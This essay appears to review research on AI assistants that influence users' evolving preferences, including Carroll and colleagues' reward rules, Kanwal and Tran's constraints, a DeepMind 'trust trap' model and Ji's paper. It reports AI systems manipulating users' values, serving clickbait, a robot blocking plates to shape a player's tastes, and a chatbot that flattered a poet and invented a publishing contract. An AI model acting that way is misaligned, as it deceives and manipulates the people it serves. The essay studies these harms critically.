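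Scoring outcomes by the user's initial values entrenches whatever he valued when the system learned about him. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would keep him one, and if he drifted back to his ordinary outlook, it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that learned his values at that point would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the system from time to time might not help, because a user who is already stuck would ask for more of the same.

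The rule can even give a system a reason to stop people from discovering that they like something. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player and a robot make onion soup, and the player comes to enjoy whichever task she does. At first she cares only about serving the soup. A robot that follows her initial values would try to keep her away from the onions, because adding even one to a pot would start to make her enjoy that task, and she might then serve less soup. A robot that scores each step by her values at the time would instead block the plates until she started adding onions and learned to like it, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate.

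An assistant that had learned Jane's tastes before her music class would treat her as the first robot treats its player. Symphonies bored her then, so it would steer her towards something else. The second robot would let her develop a new taste, but it would choose the one that was easiest to satisfy, which probably wouldn't be a taste for symphonies.

The natural shifts rule is meant to avoid entrenchment by allowing for the changes a person would have gone through anyway. This helps someone who would have outgrown a bad habit unaided, but not someone who needs help to outgrow it. Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so under this rule the assistant still makes him a poet. The constrained rule forbids the system from affecting how its user's outlook develops at all. That would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot nearly useless, since people use them to change.

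A myopic system can't carry out plans that need several steps, but some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. A system optimized only for the next click would choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would detect that readers were losing interest. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. So lengthening the horizon can remove one bad incentive and create another, as it did with Bob.

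The privileged rule works well if the designers choose the right version of the user, but they have to know which one that is. Pettigrew's weighted average is not among the eight rules. Over three steps, it would protect Bob only if his present self had more than 45% of the weight.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues casts doubt on whether any such formula could be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she starts exercising, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "ordinary" and "energetic" in place of "conspiracy theorist". Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and a rule based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

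One could object that the scores leave out something important, such as Bob ending up with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could list all such omissions in advance. They think there may be no single correct rule, but that AI assistants could still learn to behave acceptably, since people often help one another without a theory of changing selves.

### Acting only when every self agrees

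ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight rules, and Carroll and colleagues devised it themselves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction when judged from every state of mind the user could reach. The system then picks a Pareto efficient policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group would be better for one state of mind without being worse for another. The rule extends the idea that a nudge needs a person's approval both before and after it.

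One attraction is that the system never has to put two selves on a common scale, the step that caused Aneri so much trouble. It only has to determine whether ordinary Bob and the other Bob each prefer a policy to inaction by their own standards.

The drawback is that the system may hardly ever act. Inaction is the only acceptable policy in the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers who find no other acceptable policy should ask whether to build the system at all. It can also be hard to say what counts as inaction. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant can refuse or comply, and neither is clearly inaction.

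The rule also gives a veto to every self the system *could* produce, including selves nobody wants. Suppose an assistant could give Jane lessons that would lead her to love music, but could also turn her into someone who despised it. The Jane who despised music would object to the lessons, so the assistant couldn't offer them. The more ways a system can change people, the more selves can object, and the less it may do for anyone.

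Being cautious doesn't always protect the user either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He scores his situation at −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and manages two. Carroll and colleagues calculate that ParetoUD recommends this, since every self he might become would rather he drank more. But the anxious man scores drinking two units at −5, so he is less satisfied with his life than he was before. The rule compares the two outcomes by each self's standards in turn, but it never compares his satisfaction before the change with his satisfaction after it. Pettigrew found the same mistake in the reasoning of the man who would be glad to have adopted a child but would value his whole life much less.

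### Approval at the end

Carroll and colleagues say little about people who are trying to change. In an appendix, they say that Callard, like Paul, argues that decisions that change the self have no rational basis, but Callard's main claim is that aspirants change their values rationally. Their model can represent that symphonies bore someone like Jane, but not that she regards her boredom as a shortcoming. They acknowledge that the model gives users no direct way to express preferences about their own preferences, and suggest adding one.

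Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to fill part of this gap. They accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and ask which kinds of influence designers should allow. In their version of the model, a person's preferences have several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up her identity, and abstract values. They also track her beliefs separately, and distinguish what the system does from how its designers have it present information. The system tries to improve her wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

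- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be, looking back, with what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences, compared with some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make her more mistaken about facts that shape her preferences.
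- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it isn't sure what she wants.

Endorsement here is a number. If τ is everything that happened up to time *T*, and θ_T is her state of mind at that time, the constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D is high if she would now prefer that things had gone differently in some readily available way, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The constraint would stop an assistant from keeping Derek at his poetry until the end, because he would say he wished he had done something else.

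It wouldn't protect Alice or Bob, however. By the end, Alice is content with her fast food and Bob with his conspiracy theories, so D is low for both. This is the final-reward rule used as a minimum standard instead of a goal, which does less harm because the system gains nothing by raising approval above the minimum. But a system can still pass after doing something its user would have objected to, if it changes her until she no longer objects.

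Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to prevent this. The constraint of epistemic integrity works well in Bob's case, provided that the conspiracy theories are false. It helps Alice if the assistant soothed her by playing down the risks of fast food, but if the assistant simply got her to care less about her health, she would need the limit on influence.

That limit can miss some influence. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the user's average expected preferences with and without the system. Suppose an assistant was equally likely to make Effie a passionate soldier or a passionate pacifist. The two possibilities could cancel out, making the measured influence zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would fix this.

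It is harder to say how the constraints would affect Jane. Someone learning to love music has to put up with some inner conflict, because she is bored by things she thinks she ought to enjoy. An assistant could reduce this conflict by helping her listen, or by persuading her that she needn't bother with music. Kanwal and Tran seem to prefer changes that serve a person's deeper commitments. In their example, someone works to support his family until the work starts to harm his family life, and they suggest he should change his approach to work. But their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so giving up on music would satisfy it just as well as learning to love it. Pettigrew raised the same problem about Giang's wish to be less serious.

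The date of the final judgment matters too. Jane may well wish she had chosen psychology if *T* falls in the third week of the course, but she may be delighted with her choice if it falls ten years later. Kanwal and Tran note that their constraint depends on the date and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative. That would be fairer to Jane, but she might have to wait years to find out whether her assistant had treated her well.

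The limit on influence similarly depends on a baseline. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no help at all. This would leave Jane plenty of room to change, since a good tutor might change her a great deal. But it works only because people already have a rough idea of what a good tutor does. The formula doesn't contain that idea, so the designers would have to draw on it when they set the limit.

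Keeping options open probably suits an aspirant best, at least early on. Jane can try music without giving up psychology, and an assistant that is unsure what she wants would help her do both. Kanwal and Tran haven't yet turned this constraint into a formula like the others, and they leave the rest of the limits to later researchers. Nobody yet knows how an assistant that followed all five constraints would behave.

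### Assistants that keep up with their users

A simpler remedy would be for the assistant to keep learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this at Google DeepMind with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions. The assistant estimates where that point is, and after each step it moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. If λ is 0.1, the latest seven steps account for a little over half of the estimate.

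The assistant also pulls the person towards its estimate, because it keeps offering her things that suit the person it takes her to be. The strength of this pull is α. Meanwhile her circumstances are changing, and with them the values that would serve her best. She learns from experience and moves towards those values at a rate *w*. If they move at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind them by a fixed distance:

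lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is just *v*/*w*. The assistant therefore multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. With the researchers' usual settings for *w* and α, which are 0.05 and 0.1, and a speed of 0.002 per step, the results are:

| | Fraction updated at each step (λ) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 |
| Slow assistant | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Usual setting | 0.1 | 0.08 |
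| Fast assistant | 0.5 | 0.048 |

An assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user can thus hold her back a great deal, while one that updates quickly hardly slows her down. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people after a sudden change in circumstances and also found that recovery took much longer when the assistants had a strong influence and updated slowly.

The user may not notice that anything is wrong. At the usual setting, her values are only 0.02 from the assistant's estimate of them, but 0.08 behind the values that would suit her circumstances. In the model, people use an assistant more the better it matches them, and she would use this one more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

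Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when the user is far from the values that would serve her best, the assistant should weaken its pull on her and update its estimate of her faster. In their simulation, weakening the pull alone was not enough, because the assistant kept its old picture of the user and later pulled her back towards it. But both adjustments require the assistant to know which values would serve her best. If it knew that, it would already have an answer to the question that Alice's two requests raise. They say a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signs.

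They also admit that their model treats every change in circumstances as one that people ought to adapt to. If Bob's neighbours all became conspiracy theorists, the model would count his joining them as a success and an assistant that kept reminding him of his old outlook as a hindrance. A fast assistant could also mistake day-to-day wavering in a person's answers for a change of values.

Tomašev and colleagues connect their result with Pettigrew's view, arguing that an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. This is fair, but updating faster doesn't solve the problem, because even an assistant that replaced its whole estimate at every step would only know what she valued a moment ago. Pettigrew also leaves people largely free to set their own weights, so someone who gave her future selves very little weight wouldn't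 be breaking his rule.

Whether such an assistant left Jane room to aspire would depend mostly on α. If the assistant's pull was weak, it would at least not interfere. If the pull was strong, it would offer her more of the pop songs she played every evening, although she was trying to learn to like something else. The model can't represent a value she is working towards, because it includes only the values each person holds now. Jane could tell the assistant about her plans, but a designer who wanted to use that information would need a different model, one that gives some weight to what people say they hope to value as well as to what they already enjoy.

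### Whether assistants weaken people's aims

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) starts with people whose aims are still forming. A security guard in Guangdong, China, worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. He showed them to a chatbot, one of the few readers that would discuss them with him at length. Over several months it praised them more and more highly. It claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance and 30% of royalties, and it told him where to meet an agent to sign, but nobody came. When he realised the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than 500 pages of their conversations and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

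Ji thinks assistants can cause a similar problem without inventing anything. For example, a student may choose computer science because AI has made it look like a good career, and then find that AI now does much of the work beginners used to do.

Ji uses Ullmann-Margalit's distinctions to describe what goes wrong. An assistant can rank careers for a student, estimate her chances in each and draw up a plan for the best one. She may then feel that she has opted, when she has only picked an item from a list. If she accepts one sensible suggestion after another, she is drifting. If the system presents a future and she adopts it before she has had time to question it, Ji calls this conversion. Ji describes conversion as coercive, though in Ullmann-Margalit's account converts only feel compelled.

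Ji's argument also relies on Callard's view that aspirants learn only gradually what they want. Assistants tend to rush this process. Suppose Jane mentions that she might like to know more about music. Within seconds, an assistant could give her a twelve-week listening plan, a list of concerts and some encouragement. The plan may be good, but the assistant has treated her goal as settled when she is only beginning to discover it. Ji worries that people who always receive a finished plan at this stage will get worse at forming and revising their own aims.

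This worry is plausible, but Ji offers little evidence for it. In the two cases AI misled or unsettled people, but neither case shows anyone becoming less able to form aims. The guard had started writing before he used the chatbot, and the most obvious harm to him came from a series of false statements. To test the worry, researchers would have to follow people who planned their lives with an assistant and similar people who didn't, and see whether the first group became less willing to change course or less able to explain what they wanted.

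The guard's story shows why flattery is especially bad for aspirants, who still depend on other people's judgment. Someone who already knows what a good poem is can ignore empty praise, but a beginner who receives only praise loses the standard he needs to improve and may not find out for years. A system scored on his approval can raise its score by continuing to praise him.

Ji proposes three duties for AI companies and the institutions that use their systems. *Existential honesty* means admitting what a prediction cannot cover. An assistant may estimate Jane's chance of finishing a music degree, but it shouldn't suggest that the estimate tells her what a musician's life would be worth to her. This is close to Paul's view. The critics who think people can learn a good deal about unfamiliar lives from others' reports would want the assistant to pass on those reports too.

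*Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to a person's circumstances. A student with well-informed parents can treat an assistant's suggestion as one opinion among many, while someone with nobody else to ask may follow it as if there were no alternative. Ji therefore thinks that disadvantaged people face the greatest risk. They may also have the most to gain. The guard turned to a chatbot partly because so few people would talk to him about his poems, so an assistant that gave him honest criticism and told him about a local writers' group could have helped him more than it would have helped a student at a good university.

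Of the 2026 proposals, Ji's makes the most room for aspiration, because Ji considers whether people can still question and revise their aims. But Ji doesn't specify how much help is too much. Jane might ask her assistant not to let her cancel Friday's concert, as Alice asked hers to refuse unhealthy food. On Friday she says she would rather see a film. She may just be tired, in which case the assistant would help her by reminding her why she wanted to go. Or she may have learned, after a term of honest effort, that music isn't for her. The assistant can't tell from Ji's duties which is true, though honesty would at least require it to ask her and not pretend to know.

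Ji's third duty, *counterfactual reparation*, is to help people recover options they lost by following bad advice. Companies would keep lasting records of the assumptions behind their systems' recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and support those who wanted to return to an abandoned path. The guard had to print his own record and take it to the company.
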